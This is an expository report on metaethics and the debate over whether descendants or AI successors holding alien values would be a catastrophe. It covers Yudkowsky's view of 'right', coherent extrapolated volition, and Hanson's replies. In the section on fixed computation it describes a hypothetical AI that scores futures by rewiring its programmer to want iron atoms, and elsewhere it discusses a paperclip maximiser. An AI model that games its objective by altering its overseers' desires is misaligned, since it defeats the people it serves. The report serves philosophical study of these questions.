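# Metaethics and the fear or tolerance of alien values in our descendants

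## The dispute and the terms it uses

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and what would make them true. Philosophers usually approach these questions through everyday cases, such as promises and thefts, but some writers on the far future face them too. These writers expect later minds, human or artificial, to inherit control of the future from us, and they disagree about how bad it would be if these successors held values alien to ours. Some think it would be a catastrophe. Others reply that descendants have always ended up with values their ancestors would have found strange, and that the next change is no cause for special alarm.

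Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson have argued the two sides for years. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, works on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would be good for us. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. In 2008 they shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky explained that August why a superintelligence that learns from human smiles would go badly wrong.

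### From 2004 to 2008

In May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He did not treat the proposal, usually called CEV, as finished. He wrote at the top that the text should hold up until late June, then added that it had lasted two days, and he left the superseded passages in so readers could see that he was still working on it.

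Four years later he wrote about what the word "right" means. The index to the *Metaethics Sequence* on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts it, lists 38 posts, most of them dated between 20 June and 22 August 2008. Very roughly, they define "right" by a fixed standard that human minds happen to have.

The third episode began that autumn, on 12 November 2008, with a long series of posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Their main subject was whether an AI could improve itself so fast (the "foom" of the title) that it would leave everyone else behind. Most of the exchange concerns economics and computer science, but it turned to values on 9 December, when Hanson tried to explain what underlay the dispute in a post called "Two Visions Of Heritage".

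Hanson described our inheritance from the past as a growing stock of innovations in cells, in minds and in the habits of hunting, farming and industry. He wrote that these innovations carry values as well as beliefs, and he expected both to keep changing as the stock grows. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson did not seem "very upset" about this process and asked whether he could name any change of values that he would regard as a disaster. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not necessarily the one he wants. As an example of a change, he suggested that "ems", emulations of human brains running on computers, might be only mildly upset at death so long as many recent copies of them lived on. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not strike him as terrible.

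Hanson's answer is strangely mild for a question about disasters. Yudkowsky had asked what would make a change of values bad, and Hanson replied with a prediction and one reassuring case. He never said what a bad case would look like or why it would be bad.

### Three questions in one

Part of the trouble lies in how much Yudkowsky had packed into his comment. He began from a future in which very few agents share your utility function, the ranking of outcomes that sums up what you want. Such a future, he argued, should on the face of it hold very little value from your perspective. And if nothing you value would come about there anyway, then we should accept "almost any risk" to prevent it. A forecast leads to a standard, and the standard leads to a policy. Pulled apart, they answer different questions:

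1. How far will our successors' values differ from ours?
2. By what standard is the difference bad?
3. What may anyone do to prevent it?

How much our descendants' values will differ from ours is a factual question, though a hard one to answer. History, economics and AI engineering all bear on it. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that the values could differ enormously. He predicted, for instance, that if we ever meet aliens they will have no sense of humour, because only a small fraction of possible minds have one. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Joe Carlsmith attributes two separate forecasts to Hanson: AIs will resemble us more than the worriers expect, and future humans will resemble us less. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for the forecast about AIs but touches on something important with the one about humans. A reader could accept both forecasts and still not know whether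 to be upset.

For the sake of argument, Carlsmith grants Hanson the facts and supposes that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants built a world with no value at all from our perspective. Anyone who cares about the future having value would then have a reason to want more control over it, and that reason would apply to human descendants as well as machines. This conclusion depends on judging the future from our perspective. Someone who thinks our perspective has no authority over people a thousand years from now can accept the same forecast and see no reason to want more control, so the two disagree about the standard for judging the future rather than about the facts.

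A person can judge a future bad and still think that nobody has the right to steer away from it. Hanson has accused people who want to fix the values of future minds of something close to brainwashing them. Carlsmith objects with a story in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. He argues that you have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But he admits to some discomfort about playing God in this way.

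On 15 December 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if someone handed him unlimited power, and argued that refusing to use it would itself be a choice with consequences. Hanson said he would make no sudden moves and would think very carefully first. The whole exchange is about power and caution, and two people could have it even if they agreed completely on which futures are good.

Only the question of the standard belongs to metaethics. It needs some vocabulary.

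### Moral claims and claims about morality

Suppose a woman finds a wallet containing cash and the owner's address, and keeps the money. Her brother tells her that this was wrong. She replies that the owner is obviously rich and will never miss it. Their argument is in first-order ethics, which consists of claims about what is good or right. A friend then asks what the brother means by "wrong". Is there some fact about the wallet that he and his sister are both trying to get right, or is he only expressing disapproval? These questions belong to metaethics.

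The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes its subject as stepping back from a moral debate to examine the assumptions both sides share. The oldest example it discusses is Plato's *Republic*, in which Thrasymachus holds that the powerful invented justice for their own benefit, while Glaucon thinks people agreed on it to keep the peace. Socrates thinks nobody invented justice and that it is an eternal standard against which we can judge any human custom. A person could hold any of these views about the nature of justice and still choose among many views about what it requires. Some philosophers early in the twentieth century went further and claimed that metaethics had no practical implications, but the entry presents this claim as doubtful.

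Socrates is the realist of the three. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, so that keeping the money could be wrong even if every person alive approved of it. Anti-realism is the family of views that deny such independent truths. Its main branches say quite different things about the brother's remark:

- Error theory: he is trying to state a moral fact, there are no such facts, and so what he says is false.
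- Relativism: what he says can be true, but only relative to the standards of some culture or person.
- Expressivism: he is not stating a fact at all, and his words express an attitude, such as disapproval of what she did.

Glaucon fits best under relativism, since a convention can differ from one city to the next.

Reflective endorsement, which both sides of the successor dispute often invoke, is harder to classify. By this standard, a value is good if the person judging it would approve of it after learning more and reflecting. Perhaps the woman would be ashamed of her easy attitude to other people's wallets if she met the owner and thought it over. Her attitude would then fail by her own judgment, whatever her brother thinks.

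A realist can accept this standard as a way of finding the moral truth, assuming that careful reflection tends to lead people to it. Carlsmith points out that if reflection does reveal moral truth, then a future that would horrify us on full reflection really is horrifying. An anti-realist can accept the same standard without assuming any further truth, and hold that the woman's considered approval is all there is to something being good, at least for her. Two people may therefore apply the same test to a successor's values and disagree about what passing or failing means.

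### Growth and drift

Nobody in this dispute wants to freeze present values forever. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper lists among its aims that an AI should leave room for moral growth. His example is slavery, which people once regarded as normal. He suspects that something we do today will eventually look just as bad, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

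Moral growth is a change of values that the earlier holder would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith's example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. On one traditional view, we could explain to Aristotle why no person is by nature the property of another, and he would come to agree. If he had stopped later generations from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. Nobody can test whether Aristotle would agree, but people are guessing that he would when they call abolition growth and not merely change.

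The definition makes the earlier holder the judge because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Carlsmith notes that if we carelessly filled the future with beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. For the same reason, our relief that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more Greek is only weak evidence that their failure was good.

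Value drift is a change of values through causes that the earlier holder would not endorse on reflection. For example, a country might abolish slavery, then find that its most profitable crop needs forced labour, and within three generations persuade itself that slavery is natural again. The people who abolished it would reject what changed their descendants' minds. The case is less clear if a society turns against slavery only because the price of sugar has collapsed, since its ancestors might endorse the result but would not endorse its cause.

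Hanson uses "value drift" more broadly, to mean changes in values generally, whether or not anyone earlier would have approved. Similarly, *a model of value drift*, a summary of a master's thesis in economics, counts growth in wisdom as drift, along with the loss of values that people now hold dear. Hanson also has a theory of "cultural drift", which his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, names as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. From here on, this report uses "drift" in the narrow sense, except when discussing Hanson's usage.

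The two usages can hide a real disagreement about history. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases several conversations that Hanson recorded about AI and the future. In one of them the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values, and slavery is again the example. Hanson replies with changes he thinks they would deplore: we have stopped worshipping their gods, we talk back to authority, and we put romance ahead of duty to the family. He adds that arguments have rarely done much to change anyone's values; mostly the world changes and people go along with it. If he is right, the end of slavery may be too favourable an example to generalise from.

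### Three test successors

When people argue about "alien values" in general, each side can picture whichever successor suits its case. This report therefore uses three imagined successors as test cases and applies each standard for judging values to all three.

**The changed humans** are our descendants, whose values have been altered by a thousand years of cultural change. Like us, they are conscious and have human bodies and human parents. Hanson's list gives some idea of how far their values could be from ours, if we imagine ourselves as the ancients and suppose that our descendants have lost whatever we now value most. This description leaves open whether the change was growth or drift.

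**The alien traders** are conscious machine minds that keep their contracts but want things we find incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagined a similar figure in December 2008, in the form of an AI whose builder excuses himself by saying it will be a "Ricardian trading partner" for humanity, an excuse Yudkowsky did not accept. The phrase refers to the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. In the test case, the traders go on honouring contracts with much weaker humans. Whether such minds really would is a serious question, but it belongs with the forecasts.

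**The paperclip maximiser** is a powerful machine that wants only as many paperclips as possible. It has no conscious experience, so it takes no pleasure in them. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, dismisses it as a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting would favour. He may well be right, but that too is an objection to a forecast, and a standard for judging values should be able to handle a case that never occurs. In the 2004 paper's version, Yudkowsky imagines a hunter-gatherer called Fred who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but who still would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips.

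## What Yudkowsky means by "right"

Yudkowsky set out his standard in a July 2008 post called *The Meaning of Right*. Before asking what makes an act right, he asks what a human brain is doing when it labels an act "right". He admits that this is a question for cognitive science and has no moral content. He then asks what anyone should make of the answer.

### From a button to the big computation

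For Yudkowsky, value flows backward from an outcome to the actions that lead to it. If a child is lying on a railway line in front of an oncoming train, and it is right that she should live, then it is right to flip a switch that will stop the train. It is also right to pull a string that flips the switch, or to press a button that pulls the string. Yudkowsky finds this part very hard to doubt. Plenty of people can imagine that human life has no value, but hardly anyone can imagine a morality on which we should save the child but not press the button that saves her.

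A fairly simple machine could reason this way. Suppose a planner's only purpose is to save a child. It searches forward from its available actions and marks every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from the situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. When the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan and carries it out. The backward mark is this machine's version of "should", and it means only "leads to the child living".

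Backward flow explains why means are right, but it can't explain why ends are. If you ask why you should press the button, the answer leads to the string, then the switch, then the child. If you ask why the child should live, there is no obvious next step. You could say she may become a great scientist, but then someone will ask why we should want great scientists. Nor can you stop at any point you choose. Yudkowsky imagines a man who says you should give him your wallet because then he will have your money, and he should have your money.

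Yudkowsky's solution is to replace the word "should" with whatever it stands for. For the machine, that is one short phrase. For a human, it is an enormous list of questions, including whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and whether the outcome is fair. We use this computation all day without seeing it, and nobody can write out the full list, just as nobody can list the neurons in their own head.

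The computation Yudkowsky means by "right" includes both the things a person values now and the arguments that would change their mind if they heard them. A person's present values therefore only approximate the ones they would hold after hearing all those arguments, to the extent that the result would be coherent. A slave owner could be wrong about slavery by the computation in his own head if the arguments against slavery would have changed his mind.

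Yudkowsky uses an analogy with arithmetic to argue that brains don't simply make rightness up. Imagine people who have never heard of division but who, when they see a group of objects, automatically perceive the remainder after dividing its number by five. Seventeen stones look "two-ish" to them, and so do seven. They would be wrong to think that two-ishness is a physical property of the stones, like electric charge. But seventeen stones are still two-ish, and eighteen are not, whatever anyone thinks.

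### Sexiness and the pill

*2-Place and 1-Place Words*, a post from the previous month, supplies the theory's main tool. A function is a rule that takes inputs and gives an output, and its "places" are its inputs. In the post's example, an artist named Fred draws a bug-eyed monster that desires human women. Fred finds this desire natural because the monster, though alien, isn't stupid and can see that women have soft skin instead of slimy scales. Sexiness depends on two inputs, the admirer and the entity admired, but Fred treats it as depending on the entity alone, so he doesn't consider the monster's own taste.

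According to a summary that the LessWrong user MinibearRex (2012) reposted in *seq rerun 2place and 1place words*, speakers can either name the admirer or leave the admirer out, so long as they remember that each observer may have a different process for judging sexiness. Yudkowsky calls one such process "Sexiness_20934". Fred can keep using "sexiness" for his own taste, but he has to stop expecting the monster to share it.

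Yudkowsky thinks "right" works as a one-place word, meaning that whether an act is right doesn't depend on the desires of whoever is judging it. If someone slipped you a pill that made you want to kill people, he thinks it still wouldn't be right for you to kill.

| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Two-place: is killing right by the standard you hold at the time? | No | Yes |
| One-place: is killing right by the standard you hold now, before any pill? | No | No |

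The two-place version depends on the current state of your brain, which the pill has altered. The one-place version depends only on the situation, including whether anyone died, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives, and the pill doesn't change the answers to those questions. Yudkowsky concedes that you might well go out and kill after taking the pill, but says that something other than morality would then be controlling your actions.

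In Yudkowsky's theory, our minds determine what "right" refers to, much as a measuring rod could determine what "metre" refers to. Suppose some villagers define a metre as the length a certain rod has today. If a fire warps the rod next year, a metre will still be the same length, because the villagers used the rod only to pick out that length. Likewise, a later change in our minds would not change what our word "right" refers to now.

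In August he explained how he had arrived at this view. *Morality as Fixed Computation* describes an AI whose builders try to make it do whatever its programmer wants. Roughly, the AI scores a future by multiplying how much of a thing exists by how strongly the programmer wants it. Twenty units of something he weakly desires are worth 20 points, and thirty units of something he strongly desires are worth 60. If what he weakly desires is hard to get, the AI scores highest by altering him to strongly desire something easy to make, such as iron atoms, and then making many of them.

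By the two-place standard this future is splendid, since the programmer gets exactly what he wants, but nobody who hears about it asks to be altered. Yudkowsky concludes that we don't judge futures by whether the people in them get what they then want. This is probably his best argument about successors, because "they will be happy with their own values" would justify the iron atoms as well as it justifies our descendants' values. It doesn't establish the one-place theory, though, because a moral realist would also reject the iron atoms, for a different reason.

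The same post compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, the first calculates the sum, while the second calculates what it is about to display. The second can never be wrong, because any number it displays is the correct answer to what it will display. Yudkowsky thinks we resemble the first, since otherwise we could never be wrong about what is right.

### Finding out more, or changing the subject

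The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's position as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it turns a question about saving people into a prediction about the speaker, which is the same problem as with the second calculator.

Ord tried again in the comments, suggesting that perhaps each person has a question built into them, and "I should do X" means that X answers it. If the person's preferences change, does the meaning of "should" change, or was the person wrong at one of the two times?

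Yudkowsky's answer depends on what caused the change. If it came from something already in the person's question, such as an argument they were open to, they have made moral progress within the same "frame of moral reference". If it came from something they did not want, such as a hostile AI rewriting their brain, the change has harmed them, and their actions now follow something other than "should".

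So growth differs in kind from drift, because a person who grows learns more about the outputs of the same function, while drift replaces that function with another. The person may never notice the change, because they go on calling the new function's outputs "right".

Ord's test case was Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky counted her openness to those arguments as part of her question, so what Mary should do depends on what they would lead her to value. A drug with the same effect would not normally count, because it is not an argument. He admitted that deciding which influences count is itself a moral judgment. On his theory it must be, because nothing outside the function can decide it.

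This makes the distinction clear in principle but hard to apply. Another commenter, Tom McCabe, imagined that an outside power had reprogrammed everyone to like murder. When a reader said he wouldn't take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously, McCabe asked whether a time traveller from 1800 should refuse to hear our arguments against slavery on the same grounds. Yudkowsky's theory separates the two cases, provided the traveller's own function gives weight to the arguments against slavery and none to reprogramming. But the traveller can't look up what his function gives weight to, and knows only that people in the future hold opinions that shock him and seem very sure of them.

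### Why no argument moves every mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent successor would see what is right whatever its makers had put into it. He had looked for a morality outside humanity when he was young.

For any argument, there is a possible mind that hears it and does not agree. A mind is a physical system, so being convinced by an argument involves some physical event, such as a transistor going to +3 volts. It would be physically possible for engineers to build an almost identical mind in which that transistor goes to −3 volts instead.

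Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. About two to the power of a trillion minds fit into a trillion bits, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This adds less than it seems to, since a claim can have any number of chances to be false and still be true. The example of the grey man is ridiculous, but it supports his view better because it illustrates that whether an argument persuades depends on the listener as well as the argument. Yudkowsky says that if you strip out all of a mind's assumptions in the hope of finding a perfectly neutral judge, you end up with a rock.

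This argument doesn't refute moral realism, though some readers have thought it does. A later LessWrong post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, points out that it applies equally to mathematics and science. Yudkowsky's own post contains an example. Two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red, and the other gives it 2/7. They follow the same rule for updating on evidence and differ only in their starting assumptions about the barrel. Nobody would conclude from their disagreement that there is no fact about what the barrel contains. Yudkowsky has shown that intelligence alone won't lead every successor to our morality, but a moral realist can accept that.

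### The pebble-sorters

Two weeks after *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky turned the theory into a parable. The people in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* care most about making heaps of the correct size, although they can't say what makes a size correct. Long ago their Great Leader Biko declared 91 correct. Over the centuries educated opinion turned against 91, and eventually the people scattered all his heaps, including one made of 91 different gemstones. Later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19.

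The reader can see, as the Pebblesorters can't, that correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1957 (19 × 103) is prime. So the philosopher had a good argument, and the Pebblesorters had made real progress in a subject that none of them could define. Their cynics, the Heap Relativists, are wrong to say that opinion about heaps has wandered at random.

The Pebblesorters then start building an AI. The relativists warn that it might favour heaps of 8. Everyone else finds this absurd, since they think a vastly intelligent mind would easily see that 8 is incorrect. It probably would, and it might quickly work out the rule about primes. But knowing which heaps the Pebblesorters would call correct gives it no reason to build them.

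According to Yudkowsky, we and the Pebblesorters don't disagree about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* raises the question whether people who disagree morally have conflicting beliefs or only clashing attitudes. Yudkowsky's answer depends on who is arguing. Two humans are usually estimating the output of a function they largely share, so at least one of them believes something false. The Pebblesorters have a different function, for which he uses a different word, "p-right". We can agree with them that a heap of 19 is p-right and a heap of 38 is not, and they can agree with us that saving the child is right, but they don't care about what is right. In the same way, aliens who perceived remainders on division by seven would see seventeen stones as "three-ish", and nobody would have made a mistake.

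Even so, Yudkowsky insists that humans really are better than Pebblesorters, because we care about sentient lives. The Pebblesorters are p-better than we are, because they care about heaps. He says he takes the human side because it is right, not because it is human.

### The Babyeaters

The aliens in *Three Worlds Collide* are more troubling than the pebble sorters, whom nobody is tempted to imitate. Yudkowsky began publishing the novella in January 2009 and wrote it partly to illustrate his metaethics. The aliens' civilisation rests on eating babies, but they also condemn anyone who cheats by hiding a child away or who goes easier on their own child than on other people's. They seem to have duties and something very like fairness.

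The novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, calls the baby-eating aliens' civilisation "undeniably moral". He also notices that the human crew feel sure eating babies is wrong but have surprising trouble explaining why.

On Yudkowsky's theory, if the crew want a reason that would also move the Babyeaters, they are having trouble because there may not be one. The babies' deaths are a reason that moves humans. Watts's description is harder to fit into the theory, because most English speakers would say that the Babyeaters have a morality, and a horrible one. Yudkowsky has to treat this as the two-place use of the word, like saying that the monster has its own idea of sexiness. That seems a fair account of how people talk, but it also means that ordinary speakers switch between the two uses all the time, so he can't show that "right" is one-place simply by appealing to ordinary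 usage.

### Realism, relativism or neither

Many readers thought Yudkowsky was a relativist who wouldn't admit it. Allan Crossman argued this in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He wrote that it may be an objective fact whether an act is good according to one person's "blob of a computation", but that nothing outside the blobs can show that one is more correct than another.

For a relativist, a Babyeater who calls eating babies "right" may be telling the truth about what is right for Babyeaters, but Yudkowsky thinks the Babyeater is talking about something other than rightness. The two views differ more sharply over the pill. A relativist who ties "right" to whatever standards a society holds at the time has to say that killing would become right if everyone took the pill, while Yudkowsky says it would still be wrong.

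By the letter of the definition, then, Yudkowsky looks like a realist, since in his view killing is wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. But most realists also want a moral truth that the Pebblesorters are missing and that would exist even if no human had ever lived to care about it. Yudkowsky says plainly that he can't supply one. "Right" refers to our function and not the Pebblesorters' because of how human minds happen to work.

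Yudkowsky is probably best described as fixing the reference of "right" to our own values. He agrees with realists that what is right would stay the same if our values changed, and with anti-realists that the universe contains no moral standards beyond those of various minds. The example of the villagers' rod shows that these views are consistent, since a metre is an objective length even though some villagers happened to pick it.

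The weak point is the word "our". Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If each of them is referring to their own function, both may be right, and they don't disagree. Yudkowsky sensibly replies that Bob can easily be wrong about his own function, because he may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or his upbringing may be swaying him in a way he would disown if he noticed it. But Sally can correct him only if their functions largely agree, and Yudkowsky mostly just hopes that they do. He points out that humans share a brain design, and that three people who find a pie will all think of cutting it into thirds. He expects a good deal of overlap among "neurologically intact" humans, but not necessarily with psychopaths. If the overlap is small, each of us has a private "right", and Crossman's complaint applies to six billion or more blobs instead of two.

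### Is it only human preference under another name?

In one sense, the function doesn't depend on what people want. It isn't a list of their current preferences, it doesn't adjust to whatever they may want later, and it hardly refers to preferences at all. Yudkowsky imagines a man who says that interracial marriage is wrong because it disgusts him, and that this disgust is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that the man has reported an intuition, and that no general rule requires us to obey our intuitions. A proper argument would be about the marriage itself, for instance that it hurts nobody if both people consent.

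Yudkowsky agrees that survival and happiness are on the list only because creatures like us care about them. Evolution explains how we came to have this function, but the function checks whether the child lived, and evolution is not part of that check.

Theories of this kind face an older objection. In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good" in terms of natural facts. If someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether some pleasant thing is good. That question is open, whereas the meaning of "bachelor" already settles whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness must be something other than pleasure, and he thought the same test would defeat every other definition of this sort.

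Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "this big function" are like two pointers in a computer program that hold the same address. If we could write out in full what each one stands for, asking why the function is right would amount to asking why A is A. The question feels open only because we can't write either one out.

This is a fairly good answer to Moore. Two expressions can refer to one thing without anybody knowing it, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" did before people realised that both were Venus. The theory also explains why short definitions keep failing Moore's test. Any single element of rightness can be outweighed by the others: Yudkowsky would not pull the child off the tracks if doing so left everyone on Earth unable to love. So when someone says that good just means pleasant, we should expect to feel that they have left something out. But nobody has the full definition,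 so we can't check it and have to take Yudkowsky's word that it would close the question. And a Pebblesorter could defend "p-right" in the same way. Even if Yudkowsky is correct about what our word refers to, he hasn't yet given anyone a reason to care about what it refers to.

### The man who took the pill

Yudkowsky's critics can make their strongest objection while accepting everything he says about the meaning of words. Human minds have one function and Pebblesorter minds have another, and each group reserves its most solemn word for its own. Why, then, should we follow ours? Saying that ours is the right one seems to mean only that it is ours.

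The man who took the pill can recite the whole theory. He says that killing is right, and that it would still be right if somebody slipped him an antidote and he lost the desire to kill. In that case, he says, something other than morality would be controlling his actions. By "right" he now means what his new function approves of, and in that sense all of this is true.

Yudkowsky replies by asking which "should" the critic means. If it is ours, we should go by our own function, because children matter and heaps of pebbles don't. If it is the Pebblesorters', then of course one p-should sort pebbles. If it is a "should" that belongs to no standard, Yudkowsky thinks the word has no meaning left. He also doesn't believe people who claim to start without any standard. If asked whether morality might consist entirely of doing what Emperor Ming says, they will say no, and they must be using some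 standard to reject the idea.

Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry, since the man with the pill can say all those things. But the man's speech could move us only if we gave it some weight, and under our function it has none.

This reply works against a critic who also believes there are only blobs, since such a critic has no further standard to offer. It is much weaker against a realist, who thinks there is a further standard. Yudkowsky can tell her only that he sees no evidence for one and wouldn't obey it if it required him to kill babies. Many realists wouldn't obey it either, and would say that no true morality could require that.

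### The three successors

To judge a successor by Yudkowsky's standard, we apply our function to the future it would make. It doesn't matter whether the successor approves of that future.

For **the changed humans**, the verdict depends on what changed their values. If arguments that already had some hold on us led them to their new values, they have learned more about what is right, and we are wrong where they horrify us. Ord had asked about a chain of changes in which each stage approves of the next but the first would not approve of the last. This seems not to have troubled Yudkowsky, who replied that it is progress and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified at parts of our civilisation. Our horror therefore proves very little. If the cause was more like the pill, they are no longer talking about what we call right, however sincerely they use the word. Their world may still contain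 a great deal of good, because they can still be happy and free, and the function counts happiness and freedom as good.

The alien traders are not mistaken about anything. They keep their contracts, so the humans they deal with may live well, and that is good. They are conscious, and if they can be happy, their happiness probably has value too. But the incomprehensible things they want have no value in themselves, any more than heaps of 19 pebbles do. A future that belonged mostly to the traders would probably be poor compared with what we might have had, and there may be no argument that would persuade them of this.

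The paperclip maximiser fails by almost every measure of what is right. If it turns everything into paperclips, nobody survives to be happy or to control their own life. It has made no moral error, because it was never trying to do what is right. It might even compute our function more accurately than we can, if that helped it to predict us, and still make paperclips.

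## How coherent extrapolated volition separates growth from drift

If nobody can write out the function that "right" refers to, nobody can look up whether a change of values was an improvement. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed four years before he described that function, estimates the answer without writing out the function, by having an AI work out what people would want if they understood more. He was writing about what engineers should build, not about how to judge history, but the AI would still have to tell growth from drift, because predicting how people's wishes would change requires counting some changes and ignoring others.

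### Fred and the two boxes

Fred can take one of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but you know it is in box B. If you hand him box A, you do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Both come from the same desire for the diamond, and Fred would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there.

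The AI has to start from Fred as he is now, ideally from a complete readout of his brain. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether it should look instead to a few unusually wise people, whose goals might be better than everyone else's. He replied that the AI would need some idea of wisdom to find them, and could get one only from judgments that people already make. You can ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more, then put the same question to the slightly wiser person who gave that answer. You couldn't do this with a made-up word like "flongy", because you have no initial idea of what it means.

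The AI would do this for everyone alive, which meant six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote, and would give the programmers no more weight than anyone else. To explain why, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were afraid of getting it wrong. They would like to tell an American atheist in the same position to study the Qur'an, but they know he would never take that advice. They could instead tell him to distrust his present opinions, ask what he would think if he knew more, and include the whole world in the question, and he would give them the same advice.

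Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopaedia entry that restates the proposal, explains why animals, dead people and aliens are excluded from the input. The AI will find out if living people would decide on reflection to give them a say, but if the programmers wrongly include them from the start, the mistake may be permanent. Similar reasoning would exclude our successors, so the changed humans, the alien traders and the paperclip maximiser would get no vote, though on reflection we might want to give them one.

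### What the formula changes

The formula lists four changes the AI should imagine in a person. "Knew more" covers cases like the boxes, where the person lacks facts. "Thought faster" covers cases where the person has the facts but hasn't worked through them. For example, you might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought see that three ropes and a teddy bear would be enough.

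The condition "were more the people we wished we were" is more ambitious. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up his stated reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually stop believing in such beings, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

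Fred really does want Steve dead, so the AI can't settle this case by correcting a mistaken belief, as it could with the boxes. It sets the desire aside because another part of Fred disowns it, so the outcome depends on which parts of himself Fred would side with. If he were ashamed of his mercy and longed to be ruthless, the same clause would lead the AI to set aside the mercy instead. Yudkowsky thinks most people wish to be kinder than they are, but he admits this is only a hunch. He takes seriously the possibility that just 20% of humanity is nice, and that the other 80% would, on full reflection, vote to let people create conscious beings and torture them. He would not adjust the procedure to prevent that result, and would allow at most an off switch.

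The fourth change is that people "had grown up farther together". People change their minds by talking to one another, so the AI shouldn't predict what Fred would become alone in a padded cell. It shouldn't count every social influence either. Yudkowsky suggests that people might not want the AI to find the most appealing trash-talk television and predict how watching it would change them.

That exception depends on a later clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI first works out which of his desires Fred wants it to count, and then what those desires add up to. A companion clause lets the result rewrite the procedure, so the programmers' version is only a first draft. Yudkowsky accepts, though, that different first drafts might lead to different final results.

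### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky defines three measures to track several ways that predictions about what people would want can go wrong. He calls the measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can do better than that, your volition about the banana is spread out.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If you would not want the banana once you had it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it, your volition is muddled.
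- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now.

Taking box B is a short-distance volition because Fred would agree to it at once if someone told him about the diamond. Sparing Steve is a medium-distance volition because Fred might need a lot of education and argument before it became obvious to him. At long distance, Fred would find what his later self wanted incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

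When people act on one another's behalf, Yudkowsky allows only short extrapolations from what a person says they want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. Yudkowsky makes an exception for very powerful machines because he fears the alternative. In his view, a genie that warns Fred his wish will kill him, then grants it because Fred insists, has more or less murdered him. This large exception is safe only if the machine can predict Fred far better than any politician can.

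### Weighing one person against another

After the AI extrapolates each person's volition, it has to combine the results. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out, and no strong disagreement against them. A strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might prevail over a minor, muddled opposing preference held by 60%, though he gives no formula for weighing them.

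Arbital applies this to animals. Most people would gain very little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group firmly against harming them should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI.

Weighing preferences by strength can also reward the wrong people. A note added to the Arbital entry in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a problem in one version, a bargaining scheme in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and everyone else values heaven at +1 and hell at −100. For them, the gamble is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they would do better to give the 1% the entire future in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the scheme. His idea of coherence doesn't require the scheme, but the example shows how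 much depends on a detail he left open in 2004.

### Why distant selves may forbid more easily than command

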